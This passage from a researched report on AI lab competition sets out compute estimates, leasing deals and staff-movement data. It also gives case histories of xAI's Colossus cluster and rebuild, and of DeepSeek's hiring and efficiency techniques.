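Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power because labs pay different prices for different chips. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much computing power five labs were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents (each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor). Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that each true figure lies within the range shown.

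| Lab | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The method depends on what each company has disclosed. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into a number of chips using the specifications of Nvidia's processors and a guess at the mix of old and new ones. This works out to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2025, down from about 1.9 in 2023, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

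If OpenAI's computing capacity rose steadily during 2025, it averaged about a million H100-equivalents. Its $16 billion cloud bill then works out to about $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. That is close to the $2 rate used earlier for Olmo 3, so the capacity estimate is at least plausible.

Epoch AI had to combine several clues to estimate Anthropic's computing capacity. An internal OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 gigawatts, about 70% of OpenAI's. Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana and rented more elsewhere. But its cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, in which case the full-year bill would understate its capacity in December.

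The range for xAI is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. The range for DeepMind is the widest because Google owned about five million H100-equivalents and doesn't publish DeepMind's share. The split at Meta is also uncertain. Outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about evenly between frontier AI and its recommendation systems, but it shifted more of them to frontier AI later that year.

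Epoch AI's unit is based on a chip's maximum speed, so a lab whose software uses its chips inefficiently gets less computing from the same number of units. The estimates also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which would add roughly a quarter to each lab's total. Whether to count these chips is debatable, because OpenAI doesn't control them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also notes that since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts.

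### Why the final run is the wrong budget to copy

The accounts show that inference takes a larger share of a lab's compute as the lab gains customers. It took about 5% of compute spending at Z.ai, 21% at MiniMax and 40% at Anthropic. At OpenAI, it took about half of all compute in 2025. Small labs therefore put a larger share of their compute into development, which slightly narrows the gap with larger labs. At an annual rate, Anthropic spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai on compute overall, but only about 11 times as much on compute for research and training.

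Most of that development money pays for experiments. Using Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took 12% of Z.ai's spending, those runs cost about $22 million of the $183 million in the table, which leaves $161 million for everything else. Anthropic hasn't published its split, but if final runs took the same 10% share as at OpenAI, they would have cost Anthropic about $410 million out of $4.1 billion in 2025.

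An entrant that raised $410 million to match those runs would have a tenth of Anthropic's development budget for that year. It could pay for the final runs but not for the experiments that Anthropic's researchers used to choose data, architecture and settings.

Experiments before a final training run can save a lab money, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a final run costs $100 million, and an untested recipe has a one-in-four chance of producing a competitive model. A lab that goes straight to full size will need four attempts on average, costing $400 million. If $150 million of experiments raises the chance to three in four, the expected total, including the experiments, falls to about $283 million. The lab also loses fewer months to failed runs while its rivals release new models.

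Learning from other labs can reduce an entrant's budget, but the entrant still has to budget for more than one training run unless someone else has already worked out a recipe that suits its data and chips. Once the model is released, the entrant also has to pay for inference.

### Renting and owning

A lab can rent working chips from a cloud company, lease a building and fill it with chips, or build and own everything. Anthropic's contracts show how much rental terms can vary.

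| Supplier | Scale | Length | When capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $100 billion of cloud services | 10 years | About 1 gigawatt planned for 2026, more later |
| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips | 2027 to 2031 | From 2027 |
| TeraWulf | A campus of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky | 20 years | Late 2027 to early 2028 |
| SpaceX | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | Until May 2029, with 90 days' notice | Already running |

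The Amazon commitment comes from SiliconANGLE (2026), and the Google and Broadcom terms come from the investment firm InterCapital. The TeraWulf lease comes from Cape Fear Advisors, which found it in the landlord's filing.

How soon a lab can use its compute depends mostly on whether a powered building already exists. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. TeraWulf announced its lease with Anthropic in July 2026, but Anthropic won't get the campus until more than a year later. An entrant in a hurry therefore has to find capacity that is already built, and it will pay more when many others want it too.

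Renters also give up some control. Anthropic's long contracts require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can leave at any time. Amazon and Google sell compute to Anthropic, own part of the company and compete with it. A company that owns its chips can move them between research and inference without asking anyone, and can rent them out if it has too many, but it has to pay for them early. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX spent more than twice as much on AI buildings and equipment as Anthropic spent on all its compute.

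Suppliers sometimes help pay for what they sell. Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and offers it a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion borrowed to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. An entrant with little revenue may find such a backer hard to replace, because few landlords would accept a 20-year commitment from a company that might fail within two years.

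In principle, there is still a lot of compute for entrants to rent. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the total supply. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two labs start with a combined share of 20%. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles to 40% in two and a half years.

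### Anthropic in SpaceX's data centres

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built to develop its Grok models, and part of the newer Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which was more than Anthropic had spent on compute in 2025.

Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and suspects Anthropic is paying well above the usual rate. If Anthropic's payments covered only Colossus 1, they would come to about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, almost three times the usual $2. The actual rate is lower because the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, but nobody outside the companies knows how large that part is.

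Anthropic got the capacity quickly. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and no new building could have been ready in time to serve the added demand. The arrangement has since grown, and Fried reports that payments will reach $3.1 billion a month and could total $120.5 billion through 2029.

Those totals assume that neither side cancels. Either can do so with 90 days' notice, so at $3.1 billion a month only about $9.3 billion is certain at any time. SpaceX could take the chips back for Grok when Anthropic most needs them. Anthropic could leave once its other sites open, and SpaceX would then have to find another tenant.

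Commentators have judged xAI by the lease. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* argues that the data centres are the valuable asset and Grok is not, since a direct competitor is paying to use servers that would otherwise be idle. The rent, at $15 billion a year, is nearly five times what the whole AI segment earned in 2025. Grok 4's modest results, despite its record size, also support this view.

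The xAI case is weak evidence that chips don't matter. xAI had the least compute of the five labs in December 2025, so if compute matters, it should have trailed. It was also expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it may have been renting out older capacity while it moved its own work to newer chips. The lease does show that these chips were worth more to Anthropic than to xAI at the time, but Anthropic had paying customers for the extra capacity, so the difference may reflect demand for Claude as much as skill at research.

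Google is a better example of a company that has plenty of chips but still trails in some areas. It had more AI compute than any other firm, yet Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which a model programs by itself. However, outsiders don't know how many of Google's chips DeepMind could use.

### What the accounts leave out

Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" line combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of developing models. Investors can use it to calculate the company's revenue per dollar of compute, but not how much compute its staff have for research, let alone how much went to final training runs. The leaked 2025 figures separate research from inference, but Anthropic spent far less on compute that year than it does now.

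The largest contracts can also be hard to trace. Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release about the chip financing but called it only "a customer" in the regulatory filing. CoreWeave announced its Anthropic deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but left it out of its filings for the year. US regulators asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Colossus agreement as a material contract.

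For understanding how entrants can catch up, the most serious gap is in the staff figures. An estimate of 5,300 employees does not separate pretraining engineers from salespeople. Suppose research took 60% of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026, as it did in the leaked figures for 2025. Each researcher would have had about $13 million of compute a year if a third of the staff were researchers, but under $7 million if two-thirds were. An entrant would need to know which share is closer to the truth to decide how many researchers to hire for a given number of chips.

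## Career and hiring records: who works at the labs and how people move

Anthropic's accounts don't show how many of its employees do research, but its careers page lists the jobs it wants to fill. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's openings. Other researchers have tracked staff through their online career profiles or the author lists of technical papers. None of these sources gives a complete list of staff, and each misses different people.

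### Job postings

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorised the job openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Sales had become the largest category at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
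| Helping customers adopt AI (part of the sales figure) | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

If new hires follow these proportions, researchers will soon be a minority. For example, if a lab of 2,000 people, half of them researchers, hired another 2,000 at Anthropic's 12%, its share of researchers would fall to 31%. But the real share among new staff could be much higher, because one listing for a "research engineer" can lead to ten hires or none, and labs also approach well-known researchers without posting a job.

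*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter analysis, put sales at about 40% of openings at both companies. This differs from Denain and Hutcheson's figures by about ten points, probably partly because the two studies sorted jobs differently. The growth that Denain and Hutcheson measured is more reliable than either study's estimate of the sales share, because they used a single method throughout. At DeepMind, 36% of openings were in research and only 6% in sales, because Google already has people to sell DeepMind's models. OpenAI had ten named research teams but only seven research openings. The newsletter's writer suspects that OpenAI had shifted from research to shipping products, though its research teams may have been full.

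Individual listings show more about what a lab finds hard to get. OpenAI had 21 openings in chip design. Anthropic had none, but it was recruiting engineers to oversee outside firms' data-centre work, three lawyers to negotiate the contracts, and people to build simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. xAI listed 27 jobs producing human data, work that other labs mostly outsource or advertise less openly.

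### Who stays and who leaves

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of 650 million career profiles, calculated the share of people who stayed at each lab for at least two years, among those who had joined at least two years earlier. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta as a whole. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

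SignalFire's ratios may partly reflect the sizes of the labs. If it simply divided one count of moves by the other, a lab three times the size of its rival would show a ratio of three to one even when people at both were equally keen to switch. The profiles come from LinkedIn, where people describe their own careers and may not update them. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek as too new, and couldn't separate Meta's AI staff from its other employees. The people it followed must have joined by about early 2023, before most of Anthropic's growth.

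More recent figures cover only technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and anyone who deals with customers.

| Lab | Technical hires per departure | Average yearly growth since 2022 |
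|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026), down from 12 in 2023 | 27% |

A fast-growing lab will have a high ratio even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate. Growth is hires minus departures, so a little algebra separates the two:

departures = growth / (hires per departure − 1)

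At its average growth rate, Anthropic would go from 100 technical staff to 252 in a year. Dividing the 152 extra people by 21 gives about 7 departures, or 4% of the average staff over the year. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 departures, or 14%. Anthropic's staff therefore seem to have left less often than OpenAI's, if both labs grew in 2025 at roughly their average rates.

The exact ratio is less reliable, because different job definitions and dates can apparently change it a great deal. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams only two to three times faster than they were losing engineers.

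DeepMind probably gained specialists in language models and related systems, although Zeki reports a net loss of expertise in this area. Zeki bases this on the specialists' share of leavers, which was 19.2%, compared with 15.6% of joiners. DeepMind's mix of skills was therefore shifting away from language models, but if it was hiring two people for each one who left, about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left. It could still have lost expertise if those who left knew more than those who joined, which a headcount can't show.

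### DeepSeek's authors

The most detailed career record for Chinese labs comes from the author lists of their papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of 201 of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, using the affiliations recorded for their publications in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic research. Of the 201, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for only one year.

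A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers, which brought the total to 356 authors. Among the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had purely Chinese careers. Eighty had some American affiliation, and most of them were now in China.

The 31 people who had appeared on all five DeepSeek papers in 2025 were also on both papers added in the update a year later. DeepSeek therefore seems to have kept its core contributors for more than two years, although its V4 list credits some staff who had already left.

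The 2025 study probably attributes some records to the wrong people because they share a name. It places DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. It also lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, which is surprising because he built his career at a Chinese hedge fund. These errors would exaggerate foreign ties, so the share of authors with purely Chinese careers may be higher than reported. On the other hand, the catalogue misses jobs at foreign companies when the person published nothing there.

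Zegart and Johnston also argue, less convincingly, from citation counts that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press believed. The median DeepSeek author in their data had 249 citations, compared with 338 on a comparable OpenAI report, though the 31 core contributors had a median of 501. The median for all DeepSeek authors then rose to 681 in a year, partly because so many researchers cited DeepSeek's own papers, which could make even a junior engineer there highly cited.

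### Experience and AI coding tools

Chinese labs seem willing to hire people with shorter careers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compared six Chinese companies with leading American labs. For technical jobs, the American labs asked for an average of 5.5 years' experience, while the Chinese companies asked for 1.6. Part of the gap arises because Wu and colleagues counted campus recruitment as requiring no experience. Among postings that stated a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. This is consistent with Lambert having met many students on his visits.

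AI coding tools may be pushing American employers towards experienced staff. SignalFire (2026) found that twelve large technology companies were hiring about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. It attributes the drop to AI writing code so quickly that the slow part is now checking it, which senior engineers do better. Since 2022, research engineers' share of engineering jobs has grown by 28%, while the share for engineers who build user interfaces has fallen by about 25%.

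Those companies aren't frontier labs, and the fall in graduate hiring has other plausible causes. SignalFire's own 2025 report gave more weight to the end of cheap borrowing and to overhiring during the pandemic. Chinese labs also build coding agents, yet nearly 20% of their engineering openings were for campus recruits. Coding agents may reduce the need for junior programmers without making five years' experience necessary to train a model.

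### Knowledge that papers leave out

Some of what a lab knows, such as an architecture, a learning rate or the mix of data in a training run, can be written down and used by anyone who reads it. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and can't fully explain it. For example, an experienced engineer may be able to judge whether to wait or restart when a model's error suddenly jumps, or which results from small models will hold at full size. This is hard to learn without watching large training runs fail, and few organisations do runs of that size.

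In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. The ones that built a working laser had all been in contact with people who already had one.

The evidence that hires carry this kind of knowledge between AI labs is mostly indirect. According to Nolan, 60% of the technical staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. These rivals want something from them that they can't get from DeepMind's papers. It could be skill at large training runs, but it could also be raw ability, a famous name that attracts other recruits, or a few unpublished facts that a newcomer could explain in an afternoon.

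Anthropic's history is better evidence. Every lab could read the first scaling-law paper, but the authors who left to help found Anthropic had also worked on OpenAI's large models. Anthropic reached the frontier within a few years. But the founders' reputations also helped them raise money and hire, so it is hard to say how much their experience contributed by itself.

DeepSeek is a counterexample. Its first 211 authors had links to 499 institutions, only 17 of which were private companies, so there is little sign that it hired many people from American frontier labs. It seems to have learned largely by running its own training. This suggests that an entrant can reach at least the edge of the frontier without many experienced hires, though such hires probably save time. Nobody has measured how much.

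Labs' attempts at secrecy may make hiring more important. In 2025 DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish. If they are right, the embargo encouraged people with tacit knowledge to leave, even as it slowed the spread of written knowledge.

### Legal limits on moving

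A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set period after leaving. A California law from 1872 voids most of these clauses, and since 2024 the state has explicitly applied the ban to agreements signed elsewhere. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore resign from one lab and start at another the next week.

English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind held some British staff to non-competes of up to a year, while still paying them. Fortune (2025) describes strict non-competes and very high pay as among the main ways labs were trying to keep researchers.

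AI methods change quickly, so an engineer who sits out a one-year non-compete will know only last year's unpublished methods, some of which rivals will have found for themselves. The engineer's skill at running large training jobs should last much better. The non-compete therefore does more to protect the lab's secrets than to deprive the next employer of a good engineer, although that employer has to wait.

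California companies can still sue over trade secrets. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, sued Uber in 2017 over files that an engineer had downloaded before leaving. Uber settled the next year by giving Waymo about $245 million in Uber shares. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer and later OpenAI, alleging that they had taken its trade secrets. Even if a court orders files returned, engineers keep the skills they learned on the job, such as how to rescue a failing training run.

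### Offers and licensing deals

In summer 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began making personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. The sums are much less certain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million, but Meta's technology chief disputed that description. The press reported one offer worth up to $1.5 billion over several years, and Meta rejected that account too. Meta hasn't published the terms of any of these offers.

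Better-documented pay figures are smaller. OpenAI advertised a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Share awards come on top of base salary. Anthropic's awards came to at most about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the average across 5,300 employees is up to $830,000 each per year. Individual awards vary widely, and the average excludes any later rise in the value of the shares.

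Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. A lab that gives one researcher $100 million may also soon face demands for higher pay from the 50 others who worked on the same model.

A company can also hire a team through a licensing deal. It pays a start-up for the right to use its technology and also hires the founders and many of the researchers. The start-up continues with its remaining staff and can pass much of the fee to its investors. The buyer gets people who already work well together, usually faster than it could buy the whole company.

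Google made a deal of this kind with the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024. It paid about $2.7 billion to bring back the company's co-founder Noam Shazeer, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Shazeer co-led Google's Gemini models, then left for OpenAI less than two years after returning, though Google kept its licence from the deal.

Some critics see these deals as a way to avoid merger reviews, but regulators can still review them. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in 2024, Britain's competition regulator decided that the hiring amounted to a merger, though it let the deal stand. In 2025, Meta both bought 49% of the data company Scale AI and recruited its chief executive.

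### Whether talent is the scarcest input

Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* argued in 2025 that talent had become the bottleneck because compute was more abundant. It cites Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek, which all presented talent as their main advantage. But all three had far fewer chips than the leaders, which gave them a reason to emphasise talent. The claim about compute also looks weaker now, because chip rental prices rose in early 2026 and Anthropic rented a data centre from a competitor.

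Others think researchers go where the compute is. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese news article by 张 based on reporting by The Information, describes American professors leaving for Meta, Anthropic and DeepMind in 2026. In it, Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says it would be very hard to give up a company's research resources and return to students who have very little equipment. If most researchers feel the same way, a lab with enough chips should be able to recruit the people it needs.

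Compute can't fully explain these moves, though. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic was the top destination for people leaving DeepMind. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Researchers may also care more about the chips their own project gets than about the lab's total, and no lab publishes figures by project.

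Prestige matters too, and it tends to grow with success. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) reports that 51% of requests at one interview-coaching company were for Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI accounted for 16%, which leaves about 35% for Anthropic. People who pay for coaching aren't typical applicants, but Anthropic was already successful at hiring before this surge. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports that candidates accepted 88% of its technical job offers in 2025. But 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Amodei has warned staff that a growing number of people are coming for the money and not for the mission.

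Talent and compute also make each other more valuable, so it is hard to call either one the scarcest. Suppose a researcher's judgement saves a lab 2% of its research compute. That saving would be worth $100 million a year at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but less than $4 million a year at MiniMax, which was spending about $190 million a year on research and training compute in 2025. A poor entrant will usually lose a bidding war for that researcher, even if it judges their value correctly. It has a better chance with people whose value the rich labs haven't noticed yet, and Chinese labs may be finding some of them among students.

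## Case histories of new labs: xAI, DeepSeek and the start-ups founded since 2024

Three well-known entrants started within five months of one another in 2023. Elon Musk could raise billions of dollars for xAI's chips. DeepSeek, in China, had a rich parent company but couldn't freely buy the best American processors. Mistral, in Paris, had respected researchers but far less money than xAI. By the summer of 2025, xAI had briefly led one of the main capability rankings and DeepSeek had come within months of the frontier. Mistral had got close to the frontier before either of them but had since fallen further behind.

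### How xAI built Colossus

Musk set up xAI in March 2023 with 11 co-founders, most of them from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November. For Grok-2, released in August 2024, xAI rented about 24,000 H100 chips from Oracle. It then decided to build the next cluster itself, because Musk thought xAI could catch up only by moving faster than every other lab.

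Suppliers had told xAI that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 18 to 24 months to build. The company says it finished in 122 days, then doubled the number of chips in another 92. According to Nvidia, training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived.

xAI saved most of the time by using an existing building and rented generators. It moved into an empty factory in Memphis that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux, instead of building its own. By Musk's account, the factory had only 15 megawatts of power, and the first 100,000 chips needed about 120. A grid connection of that size can take years, so xAI parked rented gas generators along one side of the building while the local utility upgraded the supply.

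xAI put large Tesla batteries between the generators and the chips to absorb rapid swings in power demand. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange results, so the power they draw jumps up and down many times a minute, too quickly for generators to follow.

Rented cooling units stood on the other side of the factory. Musk said they made up about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. Liquid piped directly to the chips let engineers fit 64 of them into each rack, which also shortened the cables between chips.

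The network matters because one slow connection can hold up the whole cluster at every step. xAI chose Nvidia's AI-adapted version of Ethernet, the ordinary standard for connecting computers. Nvidia says the network carried 95% of its theoretical maximum traffic, compared with about 60% for standard Ethernet, where data streams collide and have to wait.

Other entrants may not be able to copy all of this. xAI ran its gas turbines for months without air permits, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local opponents, disputed that reading of the law and counted as many as 35 turbines. The county approved 15 in July 2025. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, the first 100,000 chips also required $2.5 billion to $3 billion up front, about half of the $6 billion xAI had raised in May 2024.

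### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, after training it with about ten times the compute of Grok 2. An early version took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

xAI's own claims were less reliable. On a competition maths test, its chart showed Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini. But Grok's score came from taking its most common answer across 64 attempts, and the chart left out the equivalent score for OpenAI's model. On the first attempt, Grok 3 did worse than o3-mini at its highest setting.

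xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, after spending about as much compute on its reinforcement learning as on its pretraining. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 73 points on its index, an average of several benchmarks, against 70 for the best models from OpenAI and Google. This put xAI first on the index 28 months after the company began, and it stayed there for about four weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.

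Scaling laws predict only small gains from more compute, so a lab with average methods could well end up with a lead as small as three points from the largest known training run.

### Why Musk said xAI "was not built right"

Eight months later, on 12 March 2026, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from its foundations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). SpaceX had bought xAI the month before, in a merger that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

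By then most of the founding team had left. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, counts nine of the 11 co-founders other than Musk. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* gives both six and ten, but nine matches the departures that the press reported by name:

| When they left | Co-founders |
|---|---|
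| 2024 | Kyle Kosic |
| 2025 | Christian Szegedy, Igor Babuschkin |
| January and February 2026 | Greg Yang, Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba |
| Around the start of March 2026 | Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang |

About a dozen senior engineers also left. Pohlen had spent only a few weeks leading Macrohard, a project to build an agent that could do any office job, and xAI reportedly paused the project when he left.

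Musk told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later stages. Insiders who spoke to the press blamed burnout and his management style. Both could be true, but neither explains why Grok was behind in coding, as Musk admitted that week. The Next Web reports that xAI staff thought it trailed Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Coding agents had become one of the most valuable uses of AI while xAI focused on cluster size, a chatbot and image generation.

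Musk never said exactly what xAI had built wrongly, but his next steps suggest that he blamed the staff at least partly. Managers from Tesla and SpaceX came in to audit the teams and identify weak performers. Musk and a colleague went back through rejected job applications, and he apologised to talented people whom xAI had turned away without an interview. xAI also hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool.

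### The rebuild and the Cursor purchase

SpaceX then agreed to buy all of Cursor for $60 billion, about twice its November 2025 valuation of $29.3 billion. Cursor had engineers who knew how to build coding agents, and it had many professional users, whose work shows which of a model's suggestions programmers keep and which they discard. That data is useful for post-training and hard to get any other way. DevOps.com reported in December 2026 that SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build.

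New models followed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | xAI releases Grok 4.5, at prices well below Anthropic's and OpenAI's |
| 12 August | xAI releases Grok 4.6, which scores near the top of the Artificial Analysis index |
| 14 September | Musk rates Grok 4.7 about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 |
| 10 November | Musk says Grok 4.8 has entered reinforcement learning and is "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 |
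| 6 December | Grok 4.8 still has no official release date |

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July (Wheatley, *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026) and Grok 4.6 in August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Grok 4.6, which came out five months after Musk's post about rebuilding, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just below Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*.

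It is hard to tell which change made the difference, because xAI had more chips than in the previous year, new managers, coding specialists and access to Cursor, all at about the same time. Some of the work behind Grok 4.6 may also predate the rebuild. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he wouldn't say xAI had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Axios also pointed out that the leading labs had stronger, unreleased models.

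Musk's forecasts since then support Belton's view. In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would beat every current model. A month later he ranked it level with Opus 5.0 but not with the newer 5.1, according to *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He now thought Grok 4.9 might match the leading models and Grok 5 might pass them. In November he again said Grok 5 would be the model to overtake them.

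Grok 4.8 also shows how a rebuild can delay a lab. In September Musk expected the 2.5-trillion-parameter model to finish training within a week, but it entered reinforcement learning only in November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that Musk attributed the delay partly to xAI replacing JAX and SGLang, two widely used software packages, with its own programs in C and C++. The new software might make later models faster to train. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which Musk called a masterpiece (Schock, *Grok 4.8*, 2026).

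### DeepSeek's origins and organisation

Liang Wenfeng made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to choose its trades. The fund bought chips for its own research, and in 2021 it spent about 1 billion yuan (roughly $155 million) on a cluster that reportedly held 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors. The United States restricted exports of such chips to China the following year. So when Liang founded DeepSeek in July 2023, it started with hardware that a new Chinese company could no longer easily buy.

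In two interviews with the Chinese business publication Waves, in 2023 and 2024, Liang said DeepSeek mostly hired recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies, and people a few years into their careers. For long-term research, he cared more about ability and curiosity than experience. Zegart and Johnston's study of DeepSeek's authors found that more than half had worked or studied only in China, which fits this description reasonably well.

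He also said that managers didn't assign research topics in advance. People followed their own ideas and recruited interested colleagues, and anyone could use the training cluster without asking for approval. Once an idea looked promising, management assigned people and chips to it. DeepSeek's method for compressing attention began this way, when a young researcher looked at how attention designs had changed and thought of an alternative. A team then spent several months making it work.

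This account comes from the company's founder, who gave it partly to attract recruits. French-Owen described something similar at OpenAI, where researchers chose their own problems, so the arrangement isn't peculiar to labs with few chips. Letting junior staff use compute freely seems more unusual for a lab with so little of it. DeepSeek could do this because High-Flyer funded it and it had few customers competing for the same machines.

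Liang told Waves that the problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also thought Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. In his view, weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and getting less out of their data doubled it again.

### Three ways DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 17 months after the company started. The model combines three techniques that each reduce either the amount of arithmetic or its cost.

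V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. Most of its layers have 256 small "experts", plus one that processes every token. A small part of the network scores the 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. A conventional model of the same total size would need 18 times as much arithmetic per token.

If most tokens go to the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers had usually dealt with this by adding a penalty to training, which evens out the load but can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score, raising that number when the expert gets too few tokens and lowering it when the expert gets too many.

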